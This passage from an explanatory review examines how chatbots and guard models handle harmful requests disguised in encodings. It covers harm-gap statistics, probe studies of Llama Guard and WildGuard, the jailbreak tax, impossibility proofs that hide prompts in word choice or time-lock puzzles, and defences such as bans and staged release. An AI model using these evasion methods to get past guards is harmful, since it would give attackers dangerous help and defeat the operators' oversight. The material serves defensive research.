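The four models differ in too many ways for a comparison to reveal what training contributes. Tülu 3 allows a cleaner comparison because its developers published a version from each of the three training stages that followed pretraining. In the first stage, the model learned to imitate example answers. In the second, it learned which of two answers people or graders preferred. In the third, it learned by reinforcement on tasks whose answers a program can check.

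| After this stage | Plain text | Look-alike letters | Harm gap lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 100 − 45 = 55 | 99 − 79 = 20 | 35 |
| Preferences | 96 − 17 = 79 | 90 − 61 = 29 | 50 |
| Reinforcement learning | 96 − 16 = 80 | 94 − 48 = 46 | 34 |

From the first stage to the last, the harm gap grew by 25 points in plain text and by 26 with look-alike letters. Most of the improvement came from fewer refusals of harmless requests. To reduce over-refusal, the developers had added training data with harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

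Training therefore helped about as much in the disguised format as in plain text, which is hard to explain if each format needs its own safety training. But the difference between the formats remained. The disguise reduced the model's harm gap by about 35 points at the start of training and about 34 at the end.

A test with only harmful requests would have missed the improvement, because refusals of those requests with look-alike letters fell from 99% to 94%, a difference of five requests that could be chance. Zhang and colleagues had made the opposite mistake in an earlier analysis. Without the results for plain text, they saw the model refusing fewer harmless disguised requests and concluded that it was recovering from the effect of the encoding. The plain-text results showed that it was refusing less in general.

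### What two guards recognise

A guard model that lets an encoded request through may have failed to detect the harm, or it may have detected the harm and still classified the request as safe. More training on verdicts might correct the second fault, but a guard that cannot read the encoded text would first have to learn to read it. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues tried to distinguish these faults in two open guard models, Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters) and WildGuard (7 billion). They used 19 encodings and the same number of harmful and harmless requests as in the study of chatbots.

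The researchers trained a probe on the guard's activations for plain-text requests to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. They then applied it, without further training, to the activations for encoded requests. They counted the guard as representing the harm in a harmful request if the probe scored that request higher than 75% of the harmless ones in the same encoding. They read the guard's verdict from the probabilities it gave to "safe" and "unsafe". If a harmful request met the probe threshold but got a "safe" verdict, they counted the guard as having represented the harm but passed the request.

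At first, the method seemed to work for most encodings. An ordinary statistical test found a signal in 17 of the 19 encodings for Llama Guard and in 12 for WildGuard. With one Caesar cipher, Llama Guard appeared to represent the harm in 77% of harmful requests but blocked none of them.

The probe's apparent success on that Caesar cipher did not mean Llama Guard could read the requests. A guard can only give verdicts, so the researchers asked the language model underlying each guard to decode them. Llama Guard's underlying model could not decode any requests in that cipher. The harmful requests averaged 86 characters and the harmless ones 74, and a probe can pick up length even when the text is unreadable. The researchers then controlled for length, required stronger signals than the probe found in undecodable text, and tested it on new requests. After these checks, the probe still separated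 harmful from harmless requests in only three encodings for Llama Guard and four for WildGuard, none of them ciphers.

This leaves open whether the guards recognised anything in the ciphers. The probe tests for a simple pattern at one place in the model, so it could miss information stored in another form. The researchers therefore call those cases unmeasured instead of concluding that the guards could not read the ciphers.

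There is fairly good evidence that Llama Guard represented harm in requests written with look-alike letters. Given one harmful and one harmless request, neither used in its training, the probe scored the harmful one higher 84.5% of the time, compared with 93.5% in plain text. The clearest cases of a guard representing harm but still passing the request involved invisible characters inserted between letters. Llama Guard passed 17 of 100 harmful requests in that format, and the probe found signs of harm in about eight of them. WildGuard passed 29, with signs of harm in about seven. The counts of eight and seven are probably underestimates, but a signal in the activations does not prove that the guard could have used it in its verdict.

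### What the guards block

The guards' verdicts are easier to interpret because they don't depend on the probe. The table shows the same subtraction for the number of requests the guards blocked out of 100 of each kind.

| Format | Llama Guard 3 | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 98 − 23 = 75 | 99 − 45 = 54 |
| Look-alike letters | 92 − 39 = 53 | 75 − 23 = 52 |
| Invisible characters between letters | 83 − 29 = 54 | 71 − 23 = 48 |
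| Words in reverse order | 65 − 29 = 36 | 73 − 29 = 44 |
| Added accents and similar marks | 79 − 42 = 37 | 25 − 5 = 20 |
| Full-width letters | 85 − 53 = 32 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

The harmless requests were on the same sensitive subjects as the harmful ones, so ordinary users would see far fewer false positives. Llama Guard blocked more harmless requests in every disguised format than in plain text, and more than twice as many in full-width letters (wide versions of ordinary letters used in East Asian typesetting). WildGuard blocked fewer harmless requests when they were disguised, and it blocked nothing in full-width letters. With look-alike letters, many more harmful requests got past WildGuard, but its harm gap barely changed because it blocked about 23 fewer requests of each kind.

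Both guards let through almost everything written in the 12 ciphers, so neither was blocking text just because it looked strange. Zhang and colleagues also looked for requests that a guard had blocked even though the probe found no sign that it had represented the harm. They found almost none, but this is weak evidence because they used a lenient threshold and a probe trained on plain versions of the same requests. With a stricter threshold and new requests, the number rose to between 7 and 26 per 100. Llama Guard's false positives on full-width letters also suggest that unusual text either made it more likely to block or was harder for it to classify.

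The wrapper had little effect on the guards. It reduced Llama Guard's harm gap by 5 to 12 points, depending on which encoding it named, but reduced the Llama chatbot's by 67. Both models come from the same family, so the chatbot's larger drop probably comes from how Meta trained it after pretraining.

The chatbots and guards differ most when they cannot decode a request. The chatbots gave almost no useful answers to such requests, harmful or harmless, whereas a guard usually lets them through. This matters if the chatbot behind the guard can read text that the guard cannot, as Wei and colleagues warned.

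Guards can also rely on surface cues unrelated to encoding. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) reports that all seven guards tested sometimes changed their verdict to harmless when a harmful answer began with the wording of a refusal. In one training dataset for guards, none of the answers that sounded like refusals were harmful, and in another, 0.58% were. A guard trained on such data can learn to associate the wording with safety, much as a spam filter learns that certain words are innocent.

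### Why whole systems can still block most attacks

The near-zero block rates on ciphers in *Unread or Unenforced?* are compatible with Xin and colleagues' finding that at least one filter could detect nearly every jailbreak they tried. The guards in *Unread or Unenforced?* were given only the requests, whereas Xin and colleagues' filters also checked answers and included o3.

As Zhang and colleagues point out, a high block rate for a whole system does not show whether a filter responded to an attack's meaning or its form. A filter that responds to form may fail as soon as attackers change the format, or may block harmless users of the same format.

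It can also be unclear whether the model itself or a separate classifier blocked a request. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a test of requests for help with evading biological screening. Every version of OpenAI's model with full safeguards refused all of them, but an early version without the separate classifiers rarely did. The results for the complete system had therefore concealed a weakness in the model's own refusals. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request without those classifiers. The test did not involve encodings, but testing encoded requests on a complete system could hide the same weakness.

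### Frontier models

The two studies used English requests and models with at most 8 billion parameters, and the comparison of chatbots relies mainly on one encoding. The results may not carry over to larger models, which can read more encodings.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a frontier model, gives direct evidence for widely spoken languages. It reports results for harmful and harmless requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. Anthropic tested the model without the separate guards it uses in its products, both with and without the claude.ai system prompt, a set of standing instructions.

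| Claude Fable 5.1 | Harmful requests handled safely | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| No system prompt | 94.67% | 0% |
| With the claude.ai system prompt | 99.53% | 0.34% |

The difference between the columns is about 95 points without the system prompt and 99 with it, so the model clearly wasn't achieving its safety score by refusing everything. This difference serves much the same purpose as a harm gap, although the first column is not strictly a refusal rate, since a safe answer can include some help.

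The model could still be weaker in one language than these averages show. If every language had the same number of requests and all the failures were in one language, the safe rate for that language would be about 97% with the system prompt but only 63% without it. Such an extreme split is unlikely. Anthropic attributes most of the model's shortfall against Claude Opus 5 to requests about illegal drugs, and *Section 8*, a summary of Anthropic's results for the earlier Claude Mythos Preview, reports minimal differences among the same seven languages. But all seven have many speakers and plenty of training text, so the results are weak evidence about languages such as Zulu or Bashkir.

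The published results are harder to interpret for encodings. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports higher refusal rates for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol on a fixed set of jailbreak tests, with high rates for Astra, though the prompts were designed to get past earlier models. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that had supplied no training data, so Astra is less likely to have simply learned to recognise particular attacks. But the rates combine different kinds of attack and do not show how Astra handled any one encoding.

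In a separate test on sensitive or easily misunderstood subjects, OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than earlier models to refuse legitimate requests. Astra could do well on both tests and still refuse harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak. To rule that out, OpenAI would have to test it on matched harmless requests transformed in the same ways as the attacks, as Zhang and colleagues did with the smaller models.

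## 2025 and 2026: attackers' costs, the limits of filtering, and controls beyond content

Refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests don't show whether a model's answers are useful enough to make an encoding worth an attacker's effort.

### How much worse the answers get

Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce Yong and colleagues' finding that GPT-4 answered 43% of harmful requests in Scots Gaelic. Most of the answers they got were empty or incoherent. They then put together 313 harmful requests and had a language model score each reply as

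(1 − *refused*) × (*specific* + *convincing*) / 2,

where *refused* is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. Nonsense therefore scores zero, the same as a refusal. On average, these scores were within about 0.01 of ratings by people. Counting every reply that wasn't a refusal as a success overstated the human ratings by 0.48.

Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1 70B. Only two scored above 0.5 against GPT-4o, and the most effective methods used one language model to rewrite requests for another. But an attacker who could pick the best of the 37 for each request would have scored at least 0.95 against each of the three models.

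To test whether jailbreaks make models less capable, the researchers also tried them on Dolphin, a model trained not to refuse. Since Dolphin complies anyway, a lower score there must come from a worse answer. They also applied each jailbreak to 171 harmless exam questions and gave them to GPT-4o. In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at preventing refusals tended to produce the worst answers. The researchers noticed the problem especially with unusual encodings, but gave no separate figure for them. The Dolphin result is more convincing. The GPT-4o result is reliable only if a model never refuses a harmless question because of its disguise, which is doubtful given how Llama 3.1 reacted to look-alike letters.

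It is easier to judge whether an answer sounds convincing than whether it is right. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, therefore made models refuse questions with known answers. They instructed or trained Llama 3.1 models to turn down mathematics or biology questions, then used eight jailbreaks to get answers anyway. They call the resulting loss of accuracy the jailbreak tax:

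tax = (*B* − *J*) / *B*.

*B* is the accuracy of the model before it learned to refuse, and *J* is the accuracy of its answers to the jailbreak, excluding refusals. If an answer's value is proportional to its accuracy, the usefulness *r* in the attacker's gain formula is one minus the tax.

The tax depended heavily on the method, and could differ greatly even between methods with similar success rates. Llama 3.1 70B normally solved 93.9% of a set of school mathematics problems. When another model kept rewriting the prompts until Llama answered, the tax reached 91%, leaving an accuracy of about 8%. Showing Llama many examples of forbidden questions with answers reduced accuracy only slightly.

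Translation was the only encoding among the eight jailbreaks. The researchers used Chinese, Serbian and Swahili as examples of languages with much, moderate and little training text. On the hardest competition problems, translation reduced the model's accuracy by more than 40%, from 44.5% to below 27%.

These refusals were artificial, so Nikolić and colleagues also tested Anthropic's own safety training in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They reworded school problems to mention subjects like bombs or drug trafficking, and the model refused most of them. Two rewriting methods got the model to answer more than 99% of the time, but its accuracy fell by up to 26% compared with versions of the problems about unicorns and magic potions. This loss was much smaller than Llama's but still large enough to spoil a task with many steps.

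The same rewriting method that made Llama lose 91% of its accuracy was among the most effective in Souly and colleagues' study. Both results can be right, because an answer can be specific and convincing but wrong. An attacker who doesn't know enough to check the answer may not notice the error until the instructions fail.

### Whether the loss shrinks as models improve

Nikolić and colleagues found the tax about as high for a Llama model with 405 billion parameters as for one with 8 billion. But all their Llama models came from one 2024 generation, and the experiment included no ciphers. Most of the loss from using a cipher can disappear when a model learns to read it. For example, GPT-4 gave valid replies in the Caesar cipher, while GPT-3.5 Turbo could not.

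Later disguises could still reduce a model's performance. The two methods that lowered Claude Opus 4's science score in Anthropic's tests imposed taxes of 56% and 34%. But skilled attackers can find methods that reduce performance much less. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced models before and after release, says in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* that its jailbreaks extract forbidden information almost as accurately as a similar model without safeguards would provide it. The institute's experts look for jailbreaks that work this well, so the finding shows what is possible, not what an ordinary user would achieve. It also doesn't separate encodings from other methods.

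There seems to be no public count of how often people use encodings in real misuse. Hayes could search his own mailbox for misspelled drug names, but the equivalent records are held by the companies that run chatbots. Public contests are a large but poor substitute. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* draws on 19 contests and counts 8.5 million conversations in which people tried to make models misbehave. But contestants may spend days on an obscure cipher because finding a new method wins a prize, while someone with a harmful aim might just try another chatbot. Even in Anthropic's contest, encodings were not the most successful method.

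### What theory rules out

Some researchers argue that filters face limits that better training cannot remove. In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) consider a filter that sees only a model's output and must judge its meaning. They assume that the model can write its answer in any reversible code the user describes, and that the user may know a code the filter doesn't. They also treat a coded text as forbidden if the recipient could decode it into a forbidden one.

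Suppose the filter permits shopping lists and forbids recipes for poison. A user could invent a code in which a particular shopping list stands for a particular recipe. The filter can't distinguish the coded list from an ordinary one, and any other permitted text could stand for forbidden text in the same way. To guarantee that no forbidden text gets through, the filter would have to block everything.

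The proof is about whether a filter can be certain, but a guard that works with probabilities can let shopping lists through because almost all of them are harmless. The user also has to explain the code to the model, so a guard that is given the request may also get the explanation. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that their strict result doesn't apply to filters that evaluate the request and the answer together, as Anthropic's exchange classifier later did. They also did not consider filters that read a model's activations.

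For requests that contain programs, they rely on Rice's theorem (1953), which implies that no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is permitted. They concede that the theorem does not strictly apply to real computers, which have limited memory. Virus scanners have the same theoretical problem, and people still find them useful.

A user can also divide a harmful task into harmless parts and ask for each in a separate conversation, so that a filter never sees the parts together. Even a filter that allows only two different answers could leak a forbidden text one bit at a time. At eight bits per character, a text of 1,000 characters would take 8,000 requests. A filter that judges each answer separately would miss this, but a company that monitors accounts would almost certainly notice so many requests. The user must also know how the parts fit together,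 so dividing up a task helps people with little expertise the least. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that developers should treat misuse as a computer security problem and add access controls and user monitoring.

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, study a different weakness, which arises when a filter has much less computing power than the model behind it. They use time-lock puzzles, which are quick to set but slow to solve. One kind asks for the remainder when

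*r* raised to the power 2ᵗ

is divided by *n*, the product of two secret prime numbers. A solver who does not know the primes has to square *r* over and over, *t* times, and using more computers at once does not help.

The person who sets the puzzle can use a shortcut. For example, if *n* = 77, *r* = 2 and *t* = 10, the solver starts with 2 and squares ten times, keeping only the remainder after dividing by 77 each time, and gets 16. The setter knows that 77 is 7 × 11, so they divide 2¹⁰ (1,024) by (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60. The remainder is 4, and 2⁴ is also 16. The shortcut hardly matters with numbers this small, but real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from *n*.

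In the proof, an attacker encrypts a harmful request so that solving such a puzzle unlocks it, and hides the result in the word choices of a harmless-looking prompt. A model built for the purpose extracts the hidden text, solves the puzzle and obeys the request. If the filter has to run much faster than the model, it can't solve the puzzle in time, and it has no other way to distinguish the prompt from a harmless one. Ball and colleagues assume that secure puzzles exist, that there is a wide variety of harmless prompts to imitate, and that the filter can't see inside the model and has to let harmless prompts through.

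Their result means that there are possible models that no fast input filter can protect. It is a mathematical version of Wei and colleagues' argument that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model. Ball and colleagues admit that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, but say that thieves have exploited contrived-looking weaknesses before. They cite a 2016 theft of more than $60 million on Ethereum, a cryptocurrency network.

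They prove a similar result for output filters, which holds even if the filter has more computing power than the model. The result matters only where harm is difficult to recognise because, as they note, an output filter is otherwise trivial to build. One of their examples is a complex business plan that subtly excludes certain kinds of customer. Clear instructions for making a known poison are much easier to recognise.

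Neither proof shows that guards must fail against ordinary encodings. A guard can undo Base64 or ROT13 with almost no computing power. Such text also looks unusual, whereas the prompts in Ball and colleagues' proof look like any others. Ordinary chatbots also don't search prompts for messages hidden in the choice of words. Strong encryption is closer to the theory. *Encrypted Prompts Bypass AI Safety Guardrails in Grok and Gemini* (Townsend, 2026) reported in August that encrypted text had got past the safety checks of both chatbots.

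Ball and colleagues mention that researchers once proposed similar puzzles as a defence against spam. Senders would have had to spend computing time on every message, which would have made sending more expensive without any need to read the contents. Controls on accounts and access can likewise make jailbreaks harder to attempt without inspecting the prompts.

### Accounts and identity

Banning an account is the closest equivalent to blocklisting a spammer's address. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the company closes an account after ten failures. Each account then has a 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or 9.6%, chance of producing a jailbreak before it closes, so an attacker needs about ten accounts on average. Getting that many is easy if new accounts are free, but hard if each one requires a different person's identity document, unless the attacker can buy stolen accounts, much as spammers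 used hijacked computers.

A chatbot has no recipients to report abuse, so the company has to rely mostly on its own guards to identify suspicious accounts. If a guard can't decode a harmful request, the request gets through and the account's record stays clean. Bans therefore work best against people who repeatedly fail with methods the company already recognises, and worst against someone whose new encoding succeeds at once.

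Bans can also punish honest users. Anthropic's 2026 guard would have blocked 0.05% of ordinary requests. If those blocks were all mistakes and were spread evenly across users, a program that sent 20,000 harmless requests would be blocked about ten times, enough for a ban under the rule above. A company can avoid this by basing bans on the share of requests blocked instead of the number, but chemists and security researchers would still trigger more false alarms than most people, and losing an account would hurt them more than losing one answer.

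Like email domain authentication, identity checks show who is responsible for a request but not whether it is harmless. They make it harder for a banned user to return under another name, but they also exclude people who lack documents or don't want to hand them over. Illegal pharmacies lost real customers when they began to ask for driving licences. It is unclear how well such checks prevent jailbreaks, and AI may make them easier to pass. The AI Security Institute already tests AI agents on tasks that include getting through a financial service's identity checks.

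### Restricted access and staged release

A company can go further and choose its users. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but did not release it to the public, because it feared the model could find and exploit security flaws in computer networks around the world. News Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive access for safety testing. The institute published its findings six days after the announcement.

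In email, this would be like accepting messages only from approved senders. It keeps out almost every attacker, whatever encoding they use, but also nearly everyone with a legitimate use for the model. An approved user can still misuse the model or lose control of an account, so the company needs to keep monitoring.

Staged release makes the restriction temporary. A company starts with a few users and admits more as it learns how well its safeguards work. A new email domain similarly earns a reputation from how people respond to its messages, but in a staged release the company is learning about its own model and guards as well as its users. The early users need to include people who seriously attack the system, because the company would learn little about rare encodings from a month of ordinary use. Anthropic has also applied this approach to individual subjects. It blocked most biology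 questions when it launched Fable 5 and relaxed the guard later.

### Paying people to report jailbreaks

Bug bounties address the shortage of reports by paying people who find and disclose jailbreaks. The AI Security Institute lists such programmes among the ways to identify and block attacks that are spreading on the internet. But someone who values the forbidden answer more than the money or credit will keep quiet. Coverage is also uneven. Townsend notes that Google's vulnerability disclosure programme does not cover jailbreaks.

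A company also has to decide how much each report is worth. In November 2026, the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they give an attacker, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) compares the proposal to the scoring system for software flaws. On such a scale, an encoding that ruins the model's answers would presumably rank low even if the model never refused requests written in it.

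### How long it takes to defeat safeguards

The AI Security Institute measures safeguards by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak, one that works on a wide range of harmful requests. Its December 2025 trends report compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, the experts broke the earlier system in 10 minutes with a publicly known method, but they needed more than seven hours, about 40 times as long, and had to invent a new method to break the later one. They still found a universal jailbreak for every system they tested.

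The improvement was uneven. Xander Davies, who leads the institute's team of attackers, says in the talk *State of Jailbreaks* that the latest models from different companies took from about 30 minutes to five hours to jailbreak. For some other kinds of harmful content, his team needed only about 10 minutes. The institute also found almost no relationship between a model's capability and its resistance to attack. Capability accounted for about 10% of the variation in robustness, and the institute attributes most of the rest to how much effort companies put into defences. It warns that a more capable model may be easier to attack if it can process a language or encoding that a weaker guard cannot.

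More recent tests also show wide differences. The Star's copy of the same article on the institute (2026) reports that Davies's team got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), by the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates what it would cost to jailbreak four models reliably into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Gray Swan measures the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds.

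| Test | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute, 2025: expert time, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| FAR.AI, July 2026: cost of a reliable jailbreak | Under $300 (Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) | Not broken (Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Gray Swan, November 2026: success per attempt, chemical misuse | 5.7% (Gemini 4 Neon) | 1.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

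If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of success after about 12 tries at a 5.7% break rate and about 50 tries at 1.4%. Break rates don't measure over-refusal, however. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index that combines attacks on a model's refusals with tests of whether it answers harmless requests.

Expert time is an imperfect measure of how difficult an attack is. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute announced an automated method for generating universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. With such a tool, an attacker may need computing power more than expertise. An attacker can also reuse a jailbreak until the company blocks it. If it takes *D* hours to find and yields *n* answers before then, each answer takes an average of *D*/*n* hours of searching. Seven hours spread over 100 answers is about four minutes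 each. A company can therefore increase the search time per answer by blocking jailbreaks sooner as well as by making them harder to find.

### Where a low leak rate is not enough

For many jailbreaks, such as those that produce insults, a small leak rate is probably as tolerable as it is for spam. For jailbreaks that produce help with weapons, the acceptable rate depends on how often people try and on what happens after they succeed.

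If people made 10,000 serious attempts a year to get help with a weapon, a system that stopped 99.9% of them, the share of unwanted mail that Gmail reports blocking, would let ten through. If every successful attempt led to an attack, and society could accept no more than one attack a century, the system could let through only one attempt in a million. But a user who gets an answer still needs materials, skill and time, and the answer may be wrong. If only one successful jailbreak in 1,000 led to an attack, the 99.9% system would meet the target. The attempt and attack figures are invented, and nobody knows the real ones well. The AI Security Institute cautions that its results don't show whether a novice could use the information its experts extracted.

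Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, further complicate the comparison with spam. Their users have no account to lose, and the developer cannot fix a jailbreak in copies that people already have. Users also do not need an encoding if they remove the safeguards themselves. According to the institute, basic techniques can cheaply remove a model's trained refusals, and users can switch off any separate guard.

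Open-weight models are also less strict to begin with. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, report that the leading open-weight model broke their rules on 44% of 1,849 prompts about cyber misuse. Every leading closed model stayed below 16%, and the best two were below 1%.

Open models reduce what an attacker gains from jailbreaking a closed one, since the attacker gains only the difference in ability. The AI Security Institute found that two recent open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. On these figures, a perfect guard on the best closed model would delay public access to its hacking abilities by about half a year.

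Such a delay can help if defenders use it to fix the software flaws that the closed model finds. Developers may also be able to keep some dangerous knowledge out of open models by removing it from their training data. The institute describes early evidence that this can work without damaging useful abilities, but says it remains unclear how precise and effective the technique would be in practice. Until that is clear, open models pose a problem that email providers never faced, because someone with a poorly protected model can use it against anyone, whereas a poor spam filter mostly harmed the people who relied on it.
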